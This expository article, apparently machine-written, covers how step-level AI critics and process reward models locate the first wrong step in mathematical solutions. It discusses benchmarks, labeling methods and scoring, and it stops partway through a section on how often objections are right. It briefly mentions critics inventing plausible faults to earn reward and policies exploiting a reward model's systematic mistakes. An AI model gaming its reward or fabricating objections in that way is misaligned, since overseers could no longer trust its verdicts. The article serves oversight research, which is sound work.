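# Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution as a test and training ground for AI critics

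## What a step-level critic does and why mathematics is used to test it

An AI critic is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and reports errors in the solution, usually with reasons. A step-level critic also identifies the step where the solution goes wrong. Developers build critics because AI output is becoming harder for people to check. A long proof or program can take an expert hours to review, and a hurried reviewer may approve an answer that only looks right. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems on work that humans cannot easily evaluate unaided.

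It is hard to reward a critic correctly during training. A critic rewarded for every objection that a reviewer finds convincing can earn reward by inventing plausible faults in sound work, while for one rewarded for agreeing with the solution, the safest course is to stay silent. Human raters cannot always correct for this. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, warned that raters may be unable to check a critique full of obscure claims and may not notice an important problem that it leaves out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, met a similar difficulty with critiques of summaries. A reviewer's acceptance does not show whether a critique is a valid critique of a poor answer or a misleading critique of a good one.

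Training a critic requires cases in which someone already knows which objections are valid. Mathematical solutions provide many such cases. Whether a line of a derivation follows from the lines before it does not depend on taste or on data that the reader cannot see. An expert, or sometimes a program, can identify the first false step, and a developer can then mark each objection right or wrong.

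### A worked example

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematical problems, in each of which human experts marked the earliest error. One problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote a five-step solution, with the steps numbered from 0.

| Step | Content of the solution | Status |
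|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any integer k | True |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | True |
| 2 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°) | False: the first error |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | True |
| 4 | So n = 28 | False, but it follows from the steps before it |

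The identity in step 2 has the wrong sign and should be cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. For the angle in the problem, cos 208° is about −0.883, while cos(−28°) is about +0.883. The error is easy to overlook because the statement before the formula is true. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for this symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ). Substituting θ = 208° gives cos 208° = cos 152°, so n = 152. No other integer in the range works, since cosine falls steadily from 1 to −1 between 0° and 180°.

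A good critique of this solution names step 2, explains that the identity is false, and offers a check that the reader can repeat. Zheng and colleagues give an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. The model accepted steps 0 and 1, questioned the identity claimed in step 2, tested it at 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and named step 2 as the first wrong step. It also stated that cos(180° + θ) = −cos θ but set this aside as not directly applicable, although substituting θ = 28° into that identity is enough to refute the step.

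The critic would miss the error if it accepted the whole solution. It might, for example, confirm that 180 − 208 is −28, that cosine is even, and that 28 lies between 0 and 180, but never check the identity.

A false objection reports an error where there is none. Suppose a critic complains that step 1 should have subtracted 720° instead of 360°. Subtracting 720° does lead straight to the right answer, since 568° − 720° = −152°, but step 1 is still correct, so the objection is false. A reviewer who checked only that the proposed alternative works might well accept the objection.

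### What the terms mean

A step is a piece of a solution that makes one logically complete move, and in practice it is often a paragraph. The first error is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. Zheng and colleagues count bad arithmetic as an error, along with invalid deductions, misapplied concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that a valid solution needs. In their test, a critic receives a problem and a list of steps and returns the index of the first error, or −1 if every step is correct.

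Detection means correctly saying that a solution contains an error, and localization means naming the step where the first error occurs. A critic can detect an error without localizing it. For example, it might work out that cos 568° is negative and cos 28° is positive, and conclude that 28 must be wrong, without finding the error in step 2. Localization is also much harder to get right by luck. A critic that tosses a coin will flag about half of all wrong solutions, but it will seldom pick the right step out of five or ten.

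A process reward model (PRM) is trained to give each step of a solution a score or a correct/incorrect label, typically without the written reasons that a critic gives. The first step it labels incorrect is its prediction of where the error lies. An outcome reward model judges the solution as a whole. A verifier judges whether a whole solution or proof is valid, and it acts as a critic when it also names the errors. The field uses these terms more loosely, and *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, notes that any kind of reward model may be called a verifier or evaluator.

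### Why labels stop at the first error

Steps 3 and 4 of the cosine solution show why nobody tries to label every step. Step 3 is true in any context, but step 4 is false as an answer to the problem, even though a careful reader would conclude it from the lines above. Two competent mathematicians could reasonably disagree about whether a critic should get credit for objecting to step 4. Zheng and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a solver finds x = 2 where x should be 3. All the later algebra may follow the rules but use the wrong number. This ambiguity doesn't arise up to and including the first error, because every step before it is correct.

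Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also supervised their models only up to the first wrong step, for more practical reasons. First, this adds little labeling work when a problem has no easily checked final answer, because a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway. Second, it allows a fair comparison with training on final answers, because the only extra information in the step labels is the location of the first mistake in a wrong solution.

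A test based on first errors can mark a critic wrong for a valid objection. This happens when a solution contains two independent errors and the critic finds only the second.

### Early history, 2022 to 2024

Researchers began judging individual steps because they worried about right answers reached by wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (November 2022), compared training a model on grade-school word problems with outcome feedback, which depends only on the final answer, and with process feedback, which judges the reasoning. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, and the team labeled every earlier step correct and that step and all later ones incorrect.

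The two methods led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but they differed in how often solutions with right final answers contained at least one faulty step. The rate was 12.4% for the best system rewarded directly for final answers and 3.8% for the best process-based system. When the reward came from a reward model that had learned from final answers, the rate was 5.5%. These numbers are rough because the human raters often disagreed. If a fault counts only when both raters marked it, 12.4% becomes 2.1% and 3.8% becomes 0.5%. If one rater is enough, they become 22.8% and 7.1%.

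Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder competition problems from a dataset called MATH and collected far more labels. They released the labels as PRM800K, which later work has used widely to train PRMs. After filtering, it contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. Before the main phase of labeling, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a set of screening questions, so some labels in the data may be wrong.

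The team mostly showed labelers solutions that its best PRM at the time rated highly even though the final answer was wrong, since the PRM had to have misjudged at least one step in each. From smaller experiments, the team estimated that this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as those from uniform sampling. The selection also skewed the dataset. About 73% of the labeled steps are correct, but only 14% of the solutions end in a correct answer, so PRM800K gives a critic few examples of complete solutions that it should pass. When the resulting PRM picked the best of many candidate solutions to each problem, its choice was right on 78.2% of the test problems, clearly beating both an outcome reward model and a majority vote among the candidates.

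The first trained critics that wrote out their objections came from a separate line of work at OpenAI, which began with text summaries. Saunders and colleagues trained models to imitate human critiques and made them produce a critique even when the summary was perfect. A separate score estimated whether the summary had a flaw. To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers had writers compose deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw in each. Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers who did not. The team also gave its models small artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, for which a program could check whether a critique was valid.

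McAleese and colleagues took the planting of errors further with CriticGPT, a critic of computer code built on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and recorded them, so that raters could tell whether a critique had caught the bug. CriticGPT found substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors who reviewed the same code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than the human reviewers did. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The team could adjust the balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones, but did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

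The team also found that critics trained without the planted bugs performed far worse. The researchers suspected that raters agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to, and that this gave the critic a poorer signal to learn from.

### Two questions about critics

A critic like CriticGPT can err in two ways. It can miss errors, which lets wrong solutions through, or it can raise false objections, which wastes a reviewer's time and, if its verdicts serve as a training signal, penalizes correct reasoning. Training can make either fault worse. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that PRMs learn from imperfect labels, and that a model trained to maximize a PRM's scores can exploit the PRM's systematic mistakes without reasoning any better. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (May 2026) still described first-error localization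 as difficult, though it based this on benchmarks published in 2025.

The other question is whether skill at locating mathematical errors carries over to empirical research claims, which rest on data, measurement or experiment and not on derivation alone. Some early results were encouraging. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues, trained on mathematics, picked a correct solution to 80.0% of the questions from a recent school chemistry exam, against 68.9% for the outcome reward model. CriticGPT, trained on code, was also useful on other material. McAleese and colleagues ran it on training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Where it reported a problem, human reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rater working without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the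 time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers that it flagged.

Neither result involves a claim that rests on an experiment. The more recent *BioPRM* (2026) comes closer, applying step-by-step checking to biological protocols and citing similar models for scientific and medical tasks. But a protocol is a list of instructions, and a reader can often see from the text alone that two of them conflict. A research finding can be wrong in ways that the text does not show. If a study reports that a drug lowered blood pressure, every sentence and calculation in it may be correct, and the conclusion may still be wrong because the patients who received the drug were healthier to begin with, so there may be no first false step for a critic to find.

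## How the first wrong step is established

Researchers establish where a solution first goes wrong in four main ways: they ask experts to read the solution, test how often continuations from each step reach the known answer, plant an error at a known place, or have a language model judge the steps. The methods differ widely in cost, and each mislabels some steps.

### Expert annotation

Zheng and colleagues had experts label the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. The problems came from four public datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (competition and olympiad problems). Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families wrote the solutions, and the team sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

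The team first standardized how the solutions were divided into steps, because some models start a new paragraph for every line while others pack several deductions into one. The team removed all line breaks and asked one of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert paragraph breaks at logical points without changing the content. The model altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

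The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed a qualifying exam. They still hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions but told them to check every step. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same verdict. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It discarded about 30% of solutions overall, including a few (under 1%) in which the annotators found no error although the final answer did not match the reference.

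| Dataset | First three experts agreed, solutions with an error | First three experts agreed, correct solutions | Solutions with a right final answer that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Experts agree less often as the problems get harder. They also agree less often on solutions with an error, partly because experts who agree that a solution is wrong can still disagree about which step is the first wrong one. On Omni-MATH, 26.6% of the error labels were decided by a vote of three to two.

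These agreement figures cover only the solutions that the team kept. Counting the discarded 30%, the first three experts agreed outright on roughly 46% of the solutions they read. The method also takes a lot of expert work, about 19,000 readings for 3,400 labels if every discarded solution went to five annotators.

Discarding disputed cases makes the labels more reliable and avoids marking a critic against a verdict the experts could not settle. But it also makes the benchmark easier and less ambiguous than the work a critic would meet in practice. A ProcessBench score measures how often a critic agrees with experts on solutions where most of the experts agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding cases may have removed particularly challenging problems, and that some remaining labels may be wrong.

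### Rollouts from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with an answer key. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct final answer. To measure it, they cut a solution off after the step and had a language model, which they called a completer, write several continuations from that point. Each continuation is a rollout. A program then compared the final answers with the reference answer. With N continuations, the "soft" score of a step is:

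score = (number of continuations that end in the reference answer) / N

A step's "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation from that step reaches the reference answer and 0 if none does. The first step labeled 0 is treated as the first error. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without any human reading them. They trained their PRM on the hard labels and acknowledged that their definition adds some noise.

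A wrong step can get a high score. Suppose the problem is to add 16/64 and 1/4, and the solver begins by canceling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. The cancellation is invalid, but 16/64 does equal 1/4. A completer continuing from here will usually write 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which is correct. If seven of the eight continuations do this and one makes a mistake, the step gets a soft score of 7/8, or 0.875, and a hard label of 1, even though an expert would identify it as the first error.

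A correct step can also get a score of zero. In the cosine problem, step 1 correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208°. If the completer used the false identity in all eight continuations, none would reach 152, and the method would label step 1 wrong.

A better completer marks fewer correct steps as wrong, but it may mark more wrong steps as correct, because a model that notices and repairs mistakes can reach the right answer from a wrong step. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Beyond the First Error* about models that write long chains of reasoning and often correct themselves. To test how far the labels depend on the completer, they had two completers, one built on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on LLaMA-3.1-8B, label the same 1,000 solutions. The two gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer.

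Rollouts require less expert labor but a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 hours of A100 chip time to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each, or about 83 seconds per step.

The method also needs a correct answer key. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. If the key were wrong, rollouts would penalize sound steps and reward steps that lead to the key's wrong answer.

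### Rollouts, model judges and human labels compared

The Qwen team at Alibaba, which built ProcessBench, also compared the sources of labels directly. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labeled about 860,000 model-written solutions twice, once using rollouts and once using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether each step was correct. They then trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of the two sets of labels, on Math-Shepherd's published data, and on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labeled dataset.

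The table gives each PRM's F1 score on ProcessBench, which is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions in which the PRM identifies the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The last column shows how often the PRM picked a solution with the right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven other tests.

| Source of labels | Samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four datasets | Right answer, best of eight |
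|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best localization on average, with the smallest dataset. Rollouts did best on grade-school problems, where a completer can usually finish correctly from a sound step, and fell far behind on olympiad problems. The cleanest comparison is between rollouts and the judge, because both labeled the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, and may have an advantage on ProcessBench because human experts also wrote its labels.

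The PRMs' errors only partly fit this explanation. The PRMs trained on OpenAI's human labels and on the judge's labels passed 87.3% and 97.1% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, respectively. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts passed only 41.3%, as one would expect if completers often fail from sound steps on hard problems. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite fault, passing 93.8% of the correct solutions and locating the first error in only 7.4% of the wrong ones.

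The ranking changes when the test is to pick a solution with a correct final answer. The Qwen team's rollouts did best on that test, although the differences are small. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rollout score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer later, not whether the current step is correct. A PRM trained on such scores partly learns to forecast final answers.

The team then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on these solutions located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the rollout labels. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct, because both methods can accept the same bad step. In the fraction example, a judge might overlook the invalid cancellation because the resulting equation is true.

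The team also tested how many of the eight continuations must succeed for a step to count as correct. Requiring only one worked best, and performance fell as the requirement rose. In a separate comparison on filtered data, hard labels clearly outperformed soft scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft score below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction the PRM has to learn. A correct step may lead to only three successful continuations out of eight because the rest of the problem is hard.

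### Planted errors with a checked position

Another way to know where an error lies is to insert it, as contractors did by hand with bugs for CriticGPT. But this does not prove that the altered line is the first wrong step. The original may contain an earlier mistake that nobody noticed, or the altered line may still follow from the earlier lines by different reasoning.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Yinghui Chi and Yuanhong Wang addressed both problems by working in formal logic, where a program can check each step. Their method has five stages.

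1. The program builds a correct chain of reasoning. Each step contains some facts, a rule and a conclusion, and a symbolic prover checks that the conclusion follows.
2. It picks a step and corrupts it in a way that fits the rule used there. Suppose the rule says that exactly one of A and B is true, and A is false. The correct conclusion is that B is true, and the corrupted step concludes that B is false.
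3. The prover tests whether the corrupted conclusion can be derived from what came before. If it can, the program rejects the example.
4. The program recomputes every later step as if the corrupted conclusion were true. The rest of the solution then follows from the error, so a critic cannot find the error just by looking for a clash with the next line.
5. Both chains are translated into ordinary language with the same names and background story.

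The derivability test does not work for every error type, because some corrupted steps reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning, such as reversing an implication or arguing in a circle. For these "structural" errors, the program checks the direction of the rule and the order in which the steps depend on each other.

In one example, the correct chain first derives that a baker makes pastries shaped like animals, then uses this to derive that he enjoys baking. The corrupted chain omits the step about the pastries. The label marks the step concluding that he enjoys baking as the first error, although a mathematician might call it a skipped line, since the conclusion is true and follows from the premises once the missing line is restored. The method also counts needless repetition of an earlier step as an error. Missing prerequisites and redundant steps together make up about a tenth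 of the 20,000 training examples.

The method needs no annotators to find the error, and the labels are exact under the program's rules. Its main weakness is a lack of realism. About 36% of the planted errors confuse "exactly one of the two" with another logical relation, which is not typical of how models fail at algebra. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors in open-ended reasoning and that the method best suits subjects with an explicit logical form. The training raised scores on ProcessBench, but only from very low to low. Yeadon and colleagues avoided planted errors in their physics study because an inserted flaw may not resemble the mistakes that models actually make.

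### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither human step labels nor an answer key. They relied on the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next piece of text. They wrote a plus sign after each step presumed correct and a minus sign after the step presumed to be the first error, and recorded how probable the model found each sign. The score for a first error at step j is:

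score(j) = log p⁻(j) + log p⁺(1) + … + log p⁺(j − 1)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after the step in parentheses. The score for "no error" is the sum of log p⁺ over all the steps.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 of being correct, each time assuming that the earlier steps are correct. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the candidates compare as follows:

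| Candidate label | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.630 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.054 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.216 |

Step 2 is the most plausible first error. A model can label solutions one at a time in this way, but Gadetsky and colleagues got better results by putting many solutions and their candidate labels in one long text and scoring them together. The earlier solutions then act as examples for the later ones. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a PRM to choose labels with a high joint score.

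Joint scoring could produce a very high score when every solution had the same label, such as "first error at step 3", regardless of where the errors really were. The model was apparently continuing the pattern of labels instead of judging the mathematics. The team added a correction to reduce this effect.

The trained PRM outperformed the same base model scoring solutions one at a time, with F1 scores of 58.3 versus 49.8 on GSM8K and 39.8 versus 26.6 on Omni-MATH. Gadetsky and colleagues say it may still trail the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 chips, versus 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same solutions, so the extra computing costs little compared with expert labels.

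The weakness of this approach is that nothing outside the model corrects the labels. If the model gives the false cosine identity in step 2 a high probability of being correct, training may reinforce the mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues could tell that their PRM had become better at finding errors, and not just more consistent, because they could test it against the expert labels in ProcessBench.

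### What counts as the first error

Some disagreements about labels arise from different definitions of an error, such as whether to count mistakes in attempts that a solver abandons or corrects. Reasoning models often try an approach, find that it fails, and start again. Yeadon and colleagues count any false statement made along the way as an error, even if the solver later repairs it, but they do not count an abandoned approach as an error in itself. A solver who applies conservation of energy and then drops the idea has therefore made an error only if the application was incorrect. Their annotators discussed how to treat such attempts more than any other question in a pilot study, in which pairs of annotators named the same step only about 43% of the time.

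The strict rule's advantage is that annotators only have to decide whether a statement is false. But it doesn't cover the steps after the first error, which may be most of the text in a long solution. Yang and colleagues therefore label those steps too. They count a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar rule.

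Yang and colleagues tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with right final answers, one without errors and one with errors that the solver corrected. The accuracy of the Qwen team's PRM fell from 98% on the first set to 88% on the second, and that of Math-Shepherd's PRM fell from 79% to 27%. How serious these drops are depends on the definition. A PRM that rejects a solution because of a repaired mistake is wrong if the question is whether the solution ends up sound, but under the strict rule it has found a real error. The strict rule suits a test of whether a critic can spot false statements, while the labels of Yang and colleagues are more useful for deciding whether a solver should continue from its current position.

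Researchers also disagree about missing justification. Zheng and colleagues count it as an error when it affects the validity of the solution. Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false just because the solver left out the derivation. If the step after a skipped derivation is wrong, they place the error in that step. Their study used physics questions with specific answers, and experts routinely skip standard derivations when answering such questions. The purpose of a proof, however, is to justify a claim. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, accept a claim in a proof only if the proof justifies it sufficiently. This rule catches proofs that assert the hard part without justifying it, but annotators have to judge how much detail is enough, which depends on the intended reader.

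A third dispute is whether the first error is the right target. Kong and colleagues argue that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the flaw that invalidates them, so an annotator who stops at the first error may record something trivial and miss that flaw. Their experts read each of 888 proofs in full and classified errors as "fatal" if they invalidated the overall reasoning, or "recoverable" if a small correction would fix them. They recorded the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it.

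One of these proofs tries to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions for curvature, which is easy to repair because the argument only needs the curvature to be constant. The fatal error is in step 9. The proof has shown that any shortest curve must be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. Under a first-error rule, the label would be step 5, and a critic that found only the sign error would get full credit.

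Yeadon and colleagues defend the first-error rule as more reliable. In an example they gave their annotators, step 2 of a solution uses a fall height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, and step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final answer. The label is step 2, because choosing step 7 would also require judging which error caused the wrong answer, and they consider that judgment less reliable. The fatal-error rule requires a similar judgment about importance, and Kong and colleagues had their annotators flag uncertain cases for discussion.

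*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a mistake may become visible only in a later step. Even the first-error rule therefore requires checking the steps before the first line that looks wrong. In the cosine solution, a reader may first notice the wrong sign at step 4 and must then work back to find the error at step 2.

Recording both the first error and the first fatal error would let researchers choose the label that fits their purpose, but experts would have to read further and make harder judgments. It also does not settle how to treat a proof that has only recoverable errors. Kong and colleagues do not count such a proof as fully correct, even though by their definition its errors do not invalidate the argument. A critic that passes a proof with one notation slip is therefore marked wrong, just as if it had passed a proof with a fatal gap.

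## How a critic is scored

Once experts have labeled the first error, marking a single answer is simple, because it only requires checking whether the critic's verdict matches theirs. It is harder to combine thousands of marks into one score that still shows whether the critic tends to miss errors or raise false objections.

### The ProcessBench score

ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on wrong solutions, where it must name the exact step, and its accuracy on correct ones. Zheng and colleagues calculate it separately for each of the four datasets:

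F1 = 2 × (accuracy on wrong solutions) × (accuracy on correct solutions) / (sum of the two accuracies)

A model's overall score is the average of its four F1s.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two accuracies. A critic that passes every solution gets 0% on the flawed ones and 100% on the correct ones, so its F1 is 0, as is the F1 of a critic that objects to every solution. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test built on recent olympiad-level problems, also reports the ordinary average of the two accuracies, called balanced accuracy. The table compares the two measures for three imaginary critics and for four models that Zheng and colleagues tested on Omni-MATH, the hardest dataset in ProcessBench.

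| Critic | Accuracy on wrong solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 100% | 50.0 | 0 |
| Strict | 90% | 40% | 65.0 | 55.4 |
| Even | 65% | 65% | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 0.9% | 98.3% | 49.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0% | 0.8% | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 36.6% | 90.9% | 63.8 | 52.2 |
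| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 65.6% | 55.4 | 53.5 |

The two smallest models have almost the same F1, even though one marks nearly every solution as correct and the other marks nearly every solution as wrong. The last two rows matter more in practice. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct have about the same F1, but GPT-4o flagged errors in 34% of the correct solutions and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in only 9%, so someone choosing between them needs to see both accuracies.

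Accuracy on wrong solutions can be misleading because a critic that marks the first error one step too late gets the same score as one that says the solution is correct.

F1 scores from different papers are not always comparable, because papers calculate F1 differently. F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of real cases that were flagged). *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, with correct solutions as the cases to find. By that measure, gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 80.3 on ProcessBench, but the same answers score about 86 by the formula of Zheng and colleagues.

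### Near misses and lucky guesses

Wu and colleagues scored each critic's answers by three standards. When a solution is wrong, the strictest standard requires the critic to identify the exact first wrong step, the second also accepts the step just before or after it, and the loosest accepts any objection. When a solution is correct, all three require the critic to accept it. Across all of ProcessBench, gpt-oss-120b was right on 84.7% of solutions by the strictest standard, 90.4% by the second, and 96.2% by the loosest.

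About two-thirds of the solutions in ProcessBench contain an error, so these figures imply that the model detected the error but named the wrong step in about 18% of those solutions. In half of these cases, it was off by only one step. Such a near miss would matter little to a human reviewer, but a training program that penalizes the named step would penalize a correct step.

Accepting answers that are close to the first wrong step also makes lucky guesses more likely. In a five-step solution, a critic that always names the middle step is within one step of the error for three of the five possible error positions.

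Even under the exact standard, a critic may earn some credit by luck. Pandit and colleagues treat a score of 50 as random guessing, which is right for a yes-or-no verdict but far too high for finding the first wrong step. A critic that tosses a coin to decide whether to object, then picks one of eight steps at random, will pass half of the correct solutions but find the right step in only one of every 16 wrong ones, for an F1 of about 11.

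A critic could do better than this without reading the mathematics if errors tended to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) propose a correction in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They calculate the accuracy of always naming the first step, always naming the middle step and always naming the last step, and subtract the highest of the three from the critic's accuracy.

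The correction matters a great deal for some tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. On several sets of failed agent runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, mostly because the labels put the failure where the agent gave up. On tests of mathematical error localization, including ProcessBench, the best positional rule did only about 1.1 times as well as random guessing. Naagarajan and Streif compared a method with its positional rule in 30 cases. The method was clearly better in six, all with language models judging ProcessBench solutions. The position of the errors therefore explains little of the high scores on ProcessBench.

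### Why localization is harder than judging steps

To find the first error, a critic must accept every earlier step and then reject the one that is wrong. If the critic judges each step correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it will locate a first error at step k with probability pᵏ. A critic that is right about 90% of steps would locate a first error at step 6 only 53% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, so this is a rough guide, but it shows how a critic can judge most steps correctly and still often fail to locate the first error.

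Accuracy on single steps can also be high when a critic misses the error. If only the last of eight steps is wrong, a critic that marks all eight as correct has an accuracy of 87.5%.

In tests, strong models score higher on judging single steps than on finding the first error. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers the actions of tool-using agents, GPT-5.2 judged 70.1% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 58.3% of cases. In the study by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 on single steps and 70.6 on first errors.

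Localization scores depend partly on the prompt, which accounts for part of GPT-5's gap. The researchers had asked it directly for the first wrong step. When they instead had it label every step and took the first one it marked wrong, its balanced accuracy on first errors rose to 76.7. The change helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more, raising its F1 from 52.5 to 62.8, but it lowered the F1 of several weaker models.

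Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *GPRM* that critics named the wrong step more often than they missed the error. When their process reward model could not see the steps after the one it was judging, it located the first error in 49.2% of cases, named another step in 37.6%, and missed the error in 13.2%. When it could see the later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. They attribute this largely to exploratory steps that look mistaken until the solver uses them.

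### From a PRM's scores to a verdict

When a PRM gives each step a score between 0 and 1, a developer has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a common threshold of 0.5. A solution passes if none of its steps scores below the threshold.

Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of a solution scores of 0.97, 0.88, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.71, and the first error is at step 4.

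| Threshold | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No error | Missed error |
| 0.5 | First error at step 4 | Correct |
| 0.7 | First error at step 3 | Detected, but at the wrong step |

Raising the threshold makes the PRM flag more solutions, so it misses fewer errors but wrongly flags more correct solutions. In wrong solutions, it can also make the PRM flag a correct step before reaching the first error, and so get the error's location wrong.

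For each of two PRMs from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K, the grade-school dataset, and applied it to the other three datasets. They then checked how much better the PRMs would have done with the best threshold for each dataset. On OlympiadBench, the larger PRM would have passed 48.1% of correct solutions instead of 31.9%. It would also have located slightly more errors, 18.9% instead of 17.9%, presumably because it would less often have flagged a correct step before reaching the error.

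A threshold that suits easy problems can be a poor choice for hard ones. But even when the researchers used the test answers to choose the best threshold, the PRM's F1 on OlympiadBench rose only from 22.9 to 27.1. No other threshold would have given a higher F1, so most of the PRM's weakness lay in the scores it gave to the steps.

### How often an objection is right

Neither F1 nor balanced accuracy depends on how many of the solutions are wrong. This makes critics easier to compare, but neither score measures how often a critic's objections are right, which a user needs to know.

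The table shows the results for a hypothetical critic that reads 2,000 solutions. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of wrong solutions, and its specificity is 95%, meaning it falsely flags 5% of correct ones.

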